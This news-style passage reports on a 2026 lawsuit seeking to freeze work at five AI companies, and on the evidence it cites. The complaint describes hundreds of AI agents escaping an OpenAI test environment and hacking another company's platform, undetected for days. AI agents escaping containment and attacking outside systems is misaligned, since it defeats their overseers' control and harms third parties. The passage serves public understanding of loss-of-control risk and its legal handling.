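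Much of the evidence in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from AI companies. The complaint begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI discovered this days later. The plaintiffs also quote Anthropic's warning to investors, two days before the suit, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Like the FTC inquiry, the case could make companies less candid about the dangers.

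No court had ruled by the day after the filing. A freeze would be an extraordinary order from a single state judge, who might well decide that the choice belongs to legislators. It would also bind only the five companies, not their competitors in China. By the MIRI researchers' estimate, such a freeze might gain about six months. If the judge lets the case continue, though, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about the incidents, and the public might learn more from them about loss of control than the companies have chosen to disclose.
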